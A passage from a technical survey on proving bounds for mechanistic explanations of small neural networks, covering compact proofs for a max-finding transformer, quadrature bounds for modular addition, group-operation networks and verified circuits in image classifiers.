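When all four numbers lie in [−1, 1] and each pair differs by at most 0.01, the products differ by at most 0.02. Bounding the two products separately gives only [−2, 2] for the difference. Differences of smooth nonlinearities are harder to bound than differences of products. *DiffRNN* (2020), which extended differential verification to recurrent networks, had to enclose σ(x + δ) − σ(x), where σ is an S-shaped function and δ is the difference between the two inputs. This requires bounding a surface over x and δ, whereas a single network requires bounding only a curve. Recurrent units also multiply such functions together. *DiffRNN* reported no known verifier at the time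 that could compute tight linear bounds for those differences.

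## Proofs about a transformer that finds the largest number

A general verifier treats an explanation as a second network and subtracts its output from the model's. An explanation can also guide the proof itself, because someone who knows which parts of a model matter can check fewer cases. In 2024, Gross and colleagues used this approach in the first study to turn a mechanistic explanation into a proved lower bound on a model's accuracy. They chose the simplest setting they could, a tiny transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, to learn whether it is possible to reason formally about a model's behaviour with less computation than running it on every input.

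### What the model does

Each input is a sequence of four tokens, which are integers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest. The model has one attention head, represents each token as a vector of 32 numbers, and has no MLP block or LayerNorm. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is under 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possibilities. Their accuracy over all possible sequences averages 99.92%.

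A model this simple splits exactly into a few paths. The prediction comes from the last position, so the last token supplies the query. Its vector affects the logits directly, and the attention head adds a weighted average of contributions from all four positions. Multiplying the weight matrices along each path turns the model into five tables. One gives the attention score for every pair of last token and attended token. A second, the copying table, gives the effect of each attended token on each logit, and a third gives the direct effect of the last token. The last two, both small, give the effects of position.

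The explanation comes from these tables. The attention score rises by about 1.24 whenever the attended token goes up by one, almost regardless of the last token. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each token gets about 3.4 times the weight of a token one lower. In the copying table, attending to 40 raises the logit for 40 more than any other logit, and nearly every token follows this pattern. The exceptions are tokens below about 7, which are the largest in only about 0.01% of sequences. Position and the direct path contribute little. Setting the positional part of the attention scores to zero leaves average accuracy at 99.93%.

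The model attends mostly to the largest token and copies it. This works less well when the second-largest token is close in value. In the sequence 9, 9, 10, 9, the 10 gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. An entry on the copying table's diagonal exceeds the others in its row by about 22 on average, so the logit for 10 exceeds the logit for 9 by roughly (0.53 − 0.47) × 22, or about 1.5. In 8, 8, 10, 8, the 10 gets 80% of the attention and the difference is about 13. Near-ties leave little room for error and cause trouble in the proofs.

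### A theorem and a computation

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem, proved by hand, that a program C returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy for any weights in this architecture. The second is a run of C on the trained weights. If C returns 0.95, the model's accuracy is at least 95%. The theorem is short and applies to all 151 models, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

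The result is a bound on average accuracy over a finite domain, not a residual bound in the sense used so far. C does use residual bounds internally, to limit the error introduced when it replaces one of the tables with something simpler.

C limits that damage by pessimal ablation, a form of patching. It gives the parts of the model outside the explanation the values that hurt performance most, chosen from a set that includes the values they really take. If the model still answers correctly, it also answers correctly with the real values. Any error this method introduces therefore counts against the explanation, whereas ordinary patching can make a circuit look better than it is.

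The hard part is choosing the set of allowed values. If C allowed any attention weights that add up to one, the worst choice would put no weight on the largest token. The model would then get every sequence wrong, and the bound would be 0%. A useful set has to exclude most combinations that the model cannot produce while staying simple enough to search.

The study is less rigorous in places than a validated-numerics proof would be. It proves the theorem for its cubic program in full but only sketches the argument for the programs that need less compute. It also does not prove that its theorems, which are stated for real numbers, hold for the floating-point arithmetic used in the runs.

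### Checking 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million

The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy, 0.9992 on average. Gross and colleagues only had enough compute to run it on inputs of up to four tokens.

The cubic proof groups sequences by their largest token, their last token and the number of other tokens below the largest. In the sequence 5, 9, 40, 20, for example, the largest token is 40, the last is 20, and the two others are 5 and 9. Instead of evaluating this sequence, the proof checks the "pure" sequences 5, 5, 40, 20 and 9, 9, 40, 20. A lemma guarantees that if the model is right on both pure sequences, for every ordering of their first three tokens, it is also right on the mixed one.

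The lemma holds because of the form of softmax. For any wrong answer, the amount by which the attention head pushes its logit above the right answer's is a weighted average over the tokens. It can be written as a fraction, with the sum of the weighted contributions on top and the sum of the weights below. Leaving position aside, adding the tops and the bottoms of the fractions for the two pure sequences gives the fraction for the mixed sequence, just as 1/2 and 3/4 give 4/6. A fraction made this way always lies between the two it came from, so a mixture of 5s and 9s can't be worse than both pure sequences. To account for position, the proof takes the worst order of the tokens and separately adds the worst positional contribution to the logits. This doesn't loosen the bound much because position hardly matters in these models.

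This leaves about 179,000 cases, a number that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The run takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and the bound averages 0.9531.

Part of the gap between the proven accuracy and the model's actual accuracy comes from how the proof counts sequences. If the largest token is 40, the last is 20 and the other two are below 40, there are 3 × 40² = 4,800 possible sequences. If the check fails for two of the 40 possible values, the proof counts only 3 × 38² = 4,332 sequences as correct. It excludes the other 468 because each contains a failing value, even if the model answers most of them correctly.

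The computation saved by the cubic proof over brute force grows quickly with longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained further models to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, there are about 10³⁶ possible sequences, and brute force would take around 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%. For 5 and 10 numbers, the bounds were 94.1% and 91.4%.

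Sampling is usually good enough for estimating average accuracy over uniformly random inputs. Gross and colleagues sampled the 20-number models and estimated 99.5% accuracy, which is closer to the truth than the proved figure. The advantage of the proof is that it works group by group, identifying sets of sequences on which the model is never wrong. The same run therefore gives a bound for any distribution over the inputs, including one that an adversary chooses, though the bound may be poor if the distribution favours groups that the proof could not certify.

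### Cheaper proofs and what they lose

A program that runs in less than cubic time can't loop over every combination of three tokens. Gross and colleagues built 100 variants that avoid this loop, and all of them rely more heavily on the explanation.

The main step is to treat all tokens at least some gap below the largest as a single group. For each largest token, the program assumes the worst attention score and the worst copying behaviour found anywhere in the group, even if these belong to different tokens. This is tolerable because the model attends much more strongly to larger tokens. In the model studied most closely, a token other than the largest typically contributes up to about 43 in favour of a wrong logit. Lower attention weight reduces this to about 1.1 for a token three steps below the largest and about 0.3 for one four steps below. The program counts any sequence with a token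 inside the gap as wrong, which applies to about 6.9% of sequences in that model.

Someone has to find suitable gaps first, and the obvious search takes longer than the brute-force proof. The search doesn't count towards the proof's length, because the run only has to check that the gaps work. The operation counts in this study therefore measure only the work of verification, not the search or the human effort of interpreting the model and writing the theorem.

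Taking separate worst cases brings back the dependency problem. Suppose two parts of the model contribute f = 10y and g = −10y + e to the right answer's lead, where y is 0 or 1 and e is 0.5 or −0.5. Their sum is e, so it is never below −0.5. But the minimum of f is 0, at y = 0, and the minimum of g is −10.5, at y = 1, so adding the separate minimums gives a lower bound of −10.5.

Gross and colleagues address this with the "mean+diff" trick. They average g over e, which gives −10y, and move this average to f. The first part becomes 10y − 10y = 0, and the second part becomes e. Their separate minima, 0 and −0.5, add up to the true minimum. The bound would stay valid if any other function of y were moved, but it is tight only if g varies little with anything except y. Otherwise, the trick can make the bound worse. The explanation is useful here because it shows which variables barely matter.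 The trick raises the sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same number of operations.

The most aggressive variants also use low-rank approximations. A rank-one table is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, so working with it needs far fewer operations than working with a full table. The attention-score table is nearly rank one. Its largest singular value, which measures the strength of its main component, is around 7,800, and the next is around 13. The program uses the main component exactly and bounds the effect of the rest.

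| Proof | Accuracy bound (mean of 151 models) | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention scores | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank direct path, error bounded by singular values only | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
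| Attention scores without multiplying out any factors | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The near-zero entry amounts to 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. They are probably the constant ones, such as 40, 40, 40, 40, where it doesn't matter which number the model attends to.

The first step down the table cuts the number of operations by a factor of four million and loses less than five points of accuracy. The next cuts it by a factor of 16 and loses 25 points. The low-rank proofs bring no measurable further reduction at this size, and one of them takes slightly more operations than the plain sub-cubic proof. For the parts of the model they handle, the number of operations grows more slowly with the vocabulary, but every variant still has to multiply out the copying table in full. Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for this multiplication. They attribute this partly to the explanation of the model,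 which doesn't cover how it copies 64 different tokens through vectors of only 32 numbers.

The last column, unexplained dimensionality, is an attempt to measure how much understanding a proof uses. It counts the numbers that the proof still has to look up in the model after making its assumptions about structure. Brute force treats the model as an unknown list of 64 logits for each of 16.8 million sequences, which makes 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof looks up only the five tables, which have 12,800 entries, or roughly 2¹⁴. Across the proofs, fewer unexplained dimensions tend to go with fewer operations, and this is the paper's quantitative evidence that shorter proofs require more understanding. However, the measure takes a proof's assumptions for granted. The count is also informative only alongside the bound, because a proof that accuracy is at least 0% looks up nothing and scores zero.

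### Small errors that compound

The attention-score table is a product of four matrices: the token embeddings, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embeddings again. The number of operations needed to multiply them grows with the square of the vocabulary size, which is practical for 64 tokens but slow for the tens of thousands in a language model. To avoid this, one can split each factor into one or two main components and a leftover. The terms that involve a main component take few operations to compute exactly, and the proof bounds the remaining product of the four leftovers without computing it.

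Adding the same amount to every attention score leaves softmax unchanged, so only differences within a row of the table matter. In the model that the researchers examined most closely, the largest such difference in the product of the leftovers is 1.85. For comparison, raising the attended token by one raises the score by about 7 on this scale, before the model divides it by √32. The actual error is about a quarter of a step and does no harm. Bounds on it vary enormously with the method:

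| Method | Bound on the largest difference | Equivalent in token steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some of the factors, bound the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the factors' largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Bound every multiplication by row differences | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the factors' Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

The row-difference method loses information because it ignores where in a row each difference occurs. For example, multiplying the row (1, 1) by a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives (2, 2), whose entries are equal because the differences cancel. The method takes the largest difference within each row of the matrix, which is 2 both times, and adds the two to get 4. The loss grows over several multiplications.

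With a bound of 97, the proof must allow for a model that attends more to a token 13 below the largest than to the largest itself. This is why the accuracy bound falls from 0.675 to 0.316 when the proof multiplies out none of the factors. A bound of 2,732 would make the result trivial because it exceeds the whole range of scores from token 0 to token 63.

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, shows roughly where the excess comes from. The four leftovers have norms of about 10, 4, 4 and 10. The product of the unrounded norms is 1,932, while the norm of the actual product matrix is about 12, so the bound is about 160 times too large. Random matrices would give nearly the same excess. When two random matrices are multiplied along a shared dimension of size 32, the product of their norms is typically √32, or about 5.7, times the norm of their product, so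 three multiplications give a factor of about 180. In wider models, the factor would be larger at every multiplication, even if the leftovers were completely random.

Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless error. To test whether the error really lacks structure, they replaced the entries of the leftovers with random numbers of similar size. The largest difference then averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The true value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftovers do have a little structure. The errors are larger for large tokens, and the researchers suspect that training tolerates more noise there because a large maximum is usually well above the second-largest number. Random leftovers would also have been harmless, but the methods that use less computation cannot prove even that. The researchers speculate that there is often no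 short, understandable reason why noise fails to build up across a network. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about typical behaviour, and in their conference slides they also list sampling and fine-tuning as possible solutions.

The difficulty has persisted in later work. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks with MLP layers, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) then aimed to remove the need to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. It outlines how to convert any crosscoder, a trained tool that describes a model's activations at many layers using one shared list of features, into a proof. The error at each layer is at most K times the error at the previous layer, plus any new error the layer introduces, where K bounds how much the layer can amplify a difference. If K were 3, an initial error of 0.1 could reach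 8.1 after four layers, even if no layer introduced new error. In a small model that writes children's stories, the method gave informative bounds for individual MLP layers but only vacuous ones for the whole model.

The new error at a layer comes largely from features that interact inside the same neuron. The crosscoder study found that training with a penalty on these interactions can reduce them. With the penalty, the share of a neuron's input that came from its strongest feature rose from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder reconstructed the activations almost as well as without it. Stronger penalties raised the share further but made the reconstruction worse.

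### Does a tighter bound mean a better explanation?

Gross and colleagues propose that the tightness of a bound can measure the faithfulness of an explanation, meaning how closely it matches what the model does. As evidence, they compare the 151 models under the same type of proof. The rank-one explanation is more faithful to models whose attention-score tables are closer to rank one, and these models tend to get tighter bounds. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio of the first singular value to the second accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness. For the models with longer inputs or a larger vocabulary, the figure is between 22% and 42%.

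This support is weaker than it looks. The proofs with the clearest trend calculate their error term from the largest singular value of the residual left by the rank-one approximation, so a model with a larger residual gets a larger error term by construction. The effect is also small. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio goes with a gain of under three percentage points in the bound.

Across different types of proof, the correlation reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. A brute-force proof uses no understanding, and its bound is perfectly tight. Gross and colleagues recognise this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group changes direction when the groups are pooled. They argue that it happens because an explanation compresses a model, and compression nearly always loses something, however good the explanation is. Tightness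 is therefore a valid measure of an explanation's quality only among proofs of about the same length.

A fairer test is whether understanding the model gives a better bound than the same amount of computation would give without it. Gross and colleagues use a simple baseline that runs the model on a fraction of the inputs and counts the rest as wrong. With the cubic proof's 2²⁵ operations, this baseline could cover about one sequence in four million and would prove an accuracy of 0.00000024, while the cubic proof reaches 0.9531. The explanation clearly improves the bound a great deal, although most of the improvement comes from the modest insight that the model splits into separate paths and averages over tokens.

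Even at a fixed proof length, a bound can be loose because the explanation is wrong or because the inequalities are crude. The mean+diff trick, for example, doubled the sub-cubic bound without changing the model. Gross and colleagues could count the trick as part of the explanation, since it works only because some quantities barely depend on some tokens. They do take the success of a particular trick as a sign of structure in the corresponding matrix. But compounding errors can loosen a bound even when there is nothing left to explain. If the leftovers had been pure noise, the short proof's bound would still have been loose. A loose bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a tight bound from a short proof is good evidence for it.

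Ayonrinde and Jaburi judged compact proofs a promising approach because they take into account many of the virtues of a good explanation. One virtue is being hard to vary, which they define as meaning that no small change to the explanation should improve its score, the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. A proof's bound and length roughly correspond to accuracy and complexity. Their view is not wholly independent, as Jaburi contributed the text of the cubic proof. The proofs confirmed, for instance, that the direct path depends little on the last token, but Gross and colleagues say that they led to no qualitatively new insight into the model.

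## Proofs about networks that do modular addition or group multiplication

The max-finding model had no MLP block, and Gross and colleagues left such blocks to future work. MLP blocks make short proofs harder to find because the matrices on either side of a ReLU layer cannot be multiplied together into one table. Two studies from late 2024 attempted proofs about networks with a ReLU layer. Both chose tasks with few enough inputs to check by brute force, so their proofs are more useful for testing explanations than for saving time.

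### Adding on a circle

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. They fixed the attention weights, so the model averages the two numbers' vectors. It then passes the result through 512 ReLU neurons and a final linear map. The trained models get all 3,481 pairs right.

Earlier researchers had worked out most of the algorithm. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle ka, where k is a multiple of 2π/59, so that counting up to 59 leads back to 0. Averaging the points for a and b gives the midpoint between them, whose horizontal coordinate is

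½(cos ka + cos kb) = cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2).

The vertical coordinate has the same form, with a sine in place of the last cosine. The midpoint therefore lies in the direction k(a+b)/2, or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. The MLP doubles this angle, so the two opposite directions become the same. The last layer then gives each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos(k(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

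This is the "pizza" algorithm. Its weakness is that the logits also scale with |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the signal almost disappears when a and b land on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The network compensates by using several values of k at once. The model that the researchers examined most closely uses 12, 18, 21 and 22 times 2π/59.

Nobody had explained how ReLUs double an angle. Earlier work had confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every input, but this doesn't give a description of the MLP shorter than the MLP itself.

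### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency k. Apart from a common scale, its activation is ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)), where the phase φᵢ differs from neuron to neuron, and it adds to the logit for c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φᵢ). The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. A sum over evenly spread phases approximates an integral, and this integral has a closed form:

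∫ ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The right-hand side contains the doubled angle. On this reading, the MLP performs numerical integration (quadrature). Each neuron acts as a rectangle under the curve. Its weight sets the rectangle's width, and the height is the curve's value at φᵢ.

To bound the error, the researchers write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear and integrates to zero, so they set it aside. The other part, without its factor of ½, gives the curve

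h(φ) = |cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)| · cos(kc + 2φ),

whose slope never exceeds 2. If rectangle i runs from vᵢ₋₁ to vᵢ, its height at a point x is wrong by at most 2|x − φᵢ|. Adding up these errors gives

|∫ h(φ) dφ − Σ wᵢ h(φᵢ)| ≤ Σᵢ ∫ 2|x − φᵢ| dx, with x running from vᵢ₋₁ to vᵢ,

where wᵢ is the width of rectangle i. This is the L·τ argument again, with the neurons' phases as the sample points. Nothing on the right depends on a, b or c, so a single sum over the neurons bounds the residual for every input and every candidate answer. A further term, Σ wᵢ|ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|, allows for output phases ψᵢ that are not exactly double.

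The bound is sensitive to uneven phases. A rectangle 0.05 wide contributes 0.00125 if φᵢ is at its centre, but 0.01 if φᵢ is 0.1 away from the centre. (The paper also writes out the integrals as sums and differences of squares, but it prints the cases for φᵢ inside and outside the rectangle the wrong way round. The reported bounds are sound only if the program has them in the right order.)

| Frequency (multiple of 2π/59) | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
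|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

These figures are fractions of the integral's average size, which is 0.85. An explanation that always predicted zero would score 1, so the bounds are non-vacuous, although this is a weak standard. On inputs where the integral is small, the bounds allow an error larger than the integral itself.

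Yip and colleagues compare how the computation needed for the quadrature bound and for brute force grows, but they give no timings. Brute force runs 512 neurons on 3,481 input pairs, which takes about 1.8 million activations, and this number grows with the square of the modulus. The quadrature bound needs only one term per neuron.

The bounds are more than ten times larger than the actual errors because they add absolute values. The rectangles overshoot the curve where phases bunch together and undershoot it in the neighbouring gap, so most of the error cancels. The researchers know of no efficient way to account for this cancellation. But because h repeats every half-turn, they can fold the phases onto half the circle, which makes the rectangles narrower and lowers the bounds by 18% to 31%.

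The result carries over to most other training runs. In 100 of 151 models, every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and output. These models contain 358 model-frequency pairs, and in 82% of them the actual errors are below 0.1. For those pairs, the median bound is 47% of the trivial one, and 99% of the bounds are smaller than the trivial one.

All of this concerns an idealised MLP. The bound omits the linear half of ReLU, the weaker frequencies in each neuron, the biases and the path around the MLP, so it does not yet limit the error in the model's logits. The omitted parts matter. The pizza formula explains 86% of the variance in the full logits, while cos(k(a+b−c)), the formula for a rival algorithm called the "clock", explains 98%. For the |x|/2 half of the MLP, the pizza formula explains 99% and the clock formula 85%. The discrepancy comes from a weaker signal at twice each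 neuron's main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a−b)) that is largest exactly where the pizza signal vanishes.

Later work also makes the distinction between the two algorithms less clear. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that clock and pizza models both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the disc on which pizza models arrange their inputs is a projection of a torus that appears in other networks.

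Extending the quadrature proof to another network requires finding a variable along which its neurons line up, which Yip and colleagues call highly labour-intensive. *Interactions between crosscoder features* instead uses a generic approximation that keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron. In the middle layer of its story-writing model, this approximation retained 63% of the full reconstruction's performance when the crosscoder was trained with the interaction penalty, and 10% without it.

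### Three explanations of one kind of network

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements and in which every element has an inverse that undoes its effect. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, worked mainly with S₅, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. For each of the 14,400 pairs of reorderings x and y, the network must output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying both in succession. The researchers trained 100 networks, each with one layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

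Two explanations of such networks already existed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) uses representation theory, which turns group elements into matrices so that combining elements becomes matrix multiplication. It proposes that the network stores x and y as matrices, multiplies them using its ReLUs and converts the product back into a group element. It doesn't explain how the ReLUs perform the multiplication.

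Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed instead that the neurons eliminate answers. For example, a neuron might be inactive if the combined reordering moves object 2 to place 4, and otherwise raise the logits of all the reorderings that don't move object 2 there. With enough such neurons, one reordering ends up with the highest logit. The reorderings that move object 2 to place 4 form a coset, a shifted copy of a smaller group inside S₅.

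Wu and colleagues found a geometric structure that connects the two accounts. It is easiest to picture with four objects. Label the corners of a tetrahedron 1 to 4, and every reordering of the labels corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. Networks trained on four objects had the corners of a tetrahedron in their weights. For five objects, the corresponding shape has five corners in four-dimensional space, and the network devotes at least one neuron to each of the 25 ordered pairs of corners (b, b′). Together they give a candidate answer z the score

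−Σ (b · Mb′) · ReLU(a · (b − b′)),

where a is a fixed vector and M is the matrix for x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the reordering that does nothing exactly when z is the right answer.

If z is right, M leaves every corner in place. Pairs with b = b′ contribute nothing, because their ReLU is zero. Different corners (at distance 1 from the centre) have a dot product of −¼, so every other pair contributes zero or more. If z is wrong, M moves some corners onto others, which gives those pairs a dot product of 1 and lowers the score. The score depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so in an idealised network of this form the right z outscores the best wrong one by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs.

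### From explanation to verifier

To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues build an idealised network that follows it exactly. Their verifier computes a lower bound on the correct logit's lead over the others in the idealised network, and an upper bound on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be correct on every input where the first bound is larger than the second, so the share of such inputs is a proved lower bound on its accuracy. Unlike most proofs for the max-finding model, this one uses an explicit residual bound for the whole network.

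Because the corner explanation is symmetric, one run of the idealised network gives its lead on every input. The residual bound splits the difference between the networks into one part from the output weights and one from the activations, much as one would split a difference of products. It also uses the fact that ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The verifier's running time grows with the square of the group's size, while that of brute force grows with the cube.

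| Verifier | Mean accuracy bound (100 models) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Corner explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |

The corner verifier proves at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 models and almost nothing for about as many others, so few models are near the mean of 50.4%. It runs three times as fast as brute force, not counting the time needed to find the corners. The researchers find them with an automated search, which they run several times, keeping the best result. A poor choice of corners can weaken the bound but can't make it invalid, because the verifier checks the choice.

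Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found 45 models that the corner explanation does not describe. In some, the vector a varies between neurons, which breaks the symmetry. Others have no neuron for certain pairs of corners, and the researchers speculate that these models approximate the sum by a numerical integral, as in modular addition. The remaining 55 models have a mean bound of 91.7% and account for nearly all of the overall average. About ten of them have bounds below 95%, although the researchers found neither fault in them. The explanation may have a subtler flaw for these models, or the proof may just be loose.

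### What the usual tests could not tell apart

Stander and colleagues supported the coset explanation with interventions on trained networks. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 contains no smaller group except the trivial one, so the coset explanation cannot be true of these networks.

| Intervention | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition mod 53 |
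|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The interventions have the same effects on networks for which the explanation must be false, so their results on S₅ give little reason to believe it. The proofs do distinguish between the explanations. For one of Wu and colleagues' example S₅ models, the corner verifier proves a lower bound of 100% on accuracy, while the coset verifier proves a lower bound of 0%.

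That 0% does not refute the coset explanation. All the S₅ networks have the properties that both earlier papers reported for individual neurons, and Wu and colleagues prove that any neuron with both properties must have the corner structure. But the coset explanation doesn't describe how the neurons fit together. Its verifier had to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves open, and the researchers acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They also wrote this verifier for an explanation that competes with their own, so someone else might find a better one. The failed bounds were still useful because they led the researchers to the models with varying vectors and missing pairs.

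Evidence other than the proofs also supports the corner explanation. S₅ has two four-dimensional representations of the kind these networks use, and *A Toy Model of Universality* found that networks learn one far more often than the other. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

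The method is less successful on other groups. The corner explanation fails for 48% of the models trained on reorderings of four objects, and for 78% of those trained on A₅, a group of 60 reorderings of five objects. Even on S₅, Wu and colleagues could not get meaningful bounds on the loss, which depends on how confident the network is as well as whether it is right.

### Testing stated conditions on data

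Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, give up guarantees for every input in exchange for tests that take far less work. They treat an explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network, along with translations from activations to the program's symbols and back. A valid explanation has to satisfy four conditions, called axioms, on all but a fraction ε of inputs:

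- After each step, the network's translated activations match the state that the program has reached from the same input.
- Each program step, given the network's own translated activations, predicts the next ones.
- Replacing the network's first few steps with the program leaves the final output unchanged.
- Replacing any single step leaves it unchanged.

The researchers count violations on test inputs and report a 95% upper confidence limit for ε. The cumulative conditions are still needed alongside the single-step ones because errors can add up. If each step fails on 5% of inputs, the single-step conditions guarantee nothing about the whole chain after 20 steps.

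Their main example is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and five variables can be true. According to their explanation, the first layer reads the clauses and 34 neurons in the second test assignments of true and false to the variables. They compared two descriptions of these neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if any of them makes the formula true. The other uses small decision trees, in which an assignment can also switch a neuron off. The simpler description gets the pattern of active neurons wrong on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the trees. A test of outputs alone would still have favoured the simpler description, because substituting it for the network up to that point changes the final answer on at most 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the trees.

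The result can also depend on how a match is defined. Palumbo and colleagues tested the clock explanation on a network that adds modulo 113. When they treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, they found no mismatches, and the upper bound on ε was 0.000335. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, ε was 1 for the step that computes the sine and cosine of k(a+b). A quadrature bound doesn't require this choice because it limits the distance between two numbers.

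## Circuits in image classifiers checked over whole input regions

The proofs about finding maxima and multiplying group elements relied on mechanisms that people had worked out by hand, for tasks whose inputs a computer can list. In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Hadad and colleagues need neither a mechanism understood in advance nor inputs that can be listed. Their networks process images, which vary continuously, and a search program picks the circuit, calling a standard verifier at every step to prove a residual bound.

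### Two kinds of robustness

Both of their guarantees start from a few chosen images and a ball around each one, which contains every image that differs from it by at most ε in any pixel. A circuit is input-robust if it has a residual bound of δ over the balls, with the removed components fixed at a chosen value such as zero:

|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the balls,

where f is the network and f_C the circuit.

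Patching robustness fixes the image and varies the patch. It requires

|f_C(x | a) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every a in A,

where x is one of the chosen images and A contains every combination of activations that the removed components produce when the network runs on some image in a region. This responds to a common complaint about patching with zeros or averages, which is that the network may never produce those values itself.

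### Joining the circuit to the network

To check input robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the original network and the circuit into one network, which they call a siamese encoding. They build the circuit by copying the original network and replacing each removed component in the copy with its fixed value, then connect both halves to the same input. For a classifier with ten classes, the joint network has twenty outputs, ten from each half. The verifier searches the ball for an image on which the two halves' outputs differ by more than δ. If it proves that no such image exists, the circuit is input-robust on that ball.

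For patching robustness, the halves receive different images. The full network runs on an image z that can be anywhere in the region, while the circuit runs on the fixed image x. Extra connections carry the activation of each removed component from the full network to the matching place in the circuit. This keeps the patched values tied to a single image z, whereas a separate interval for each value would also allow combinations that no image produces. The verifier compares the circuit's output with f(x), a constant computed in advance. A version with three branches checks both kinds of robustness at once.

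The encoding works with an existing verifier, α,β-CROWN, but it loses the advantage of differential verification, so the verifier has to establish through branch and bound that the two halves behave alike. *SimCert* (2026), a method from network compression, might help, because a circuit patched with zeros is a kind of pruned network. It gives probabilistic guarantees that a pruned network behaves like the original by propagating the two together. Wherever pruning has removed a neuron, it inserts a dummy neuron with value zero so that the layers still line up.

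### Searching for a small circuit

The search is greedy. It starts with the whole network and goes through the components from the last layer to the first, removing each one only if the verifier proves that the circuit would still satisfy the bound without it. Most checks have a limit of 45 seconds, and if a check runs out of time, the component stays.

The final circuit therefore has a proved bound, but a smaller circuit may have one too. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four notions of minimality. The XOR network from the first section can illustrate them. Its six nodes are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. A circuit is valid here if the XOR of its nodes is x₂, the full network's output.

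| Notion | Requirement for a valid circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is impossible to remove on its own | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Every component is impossible to remove on its own | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No set of components can be removed, even together | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No valid circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

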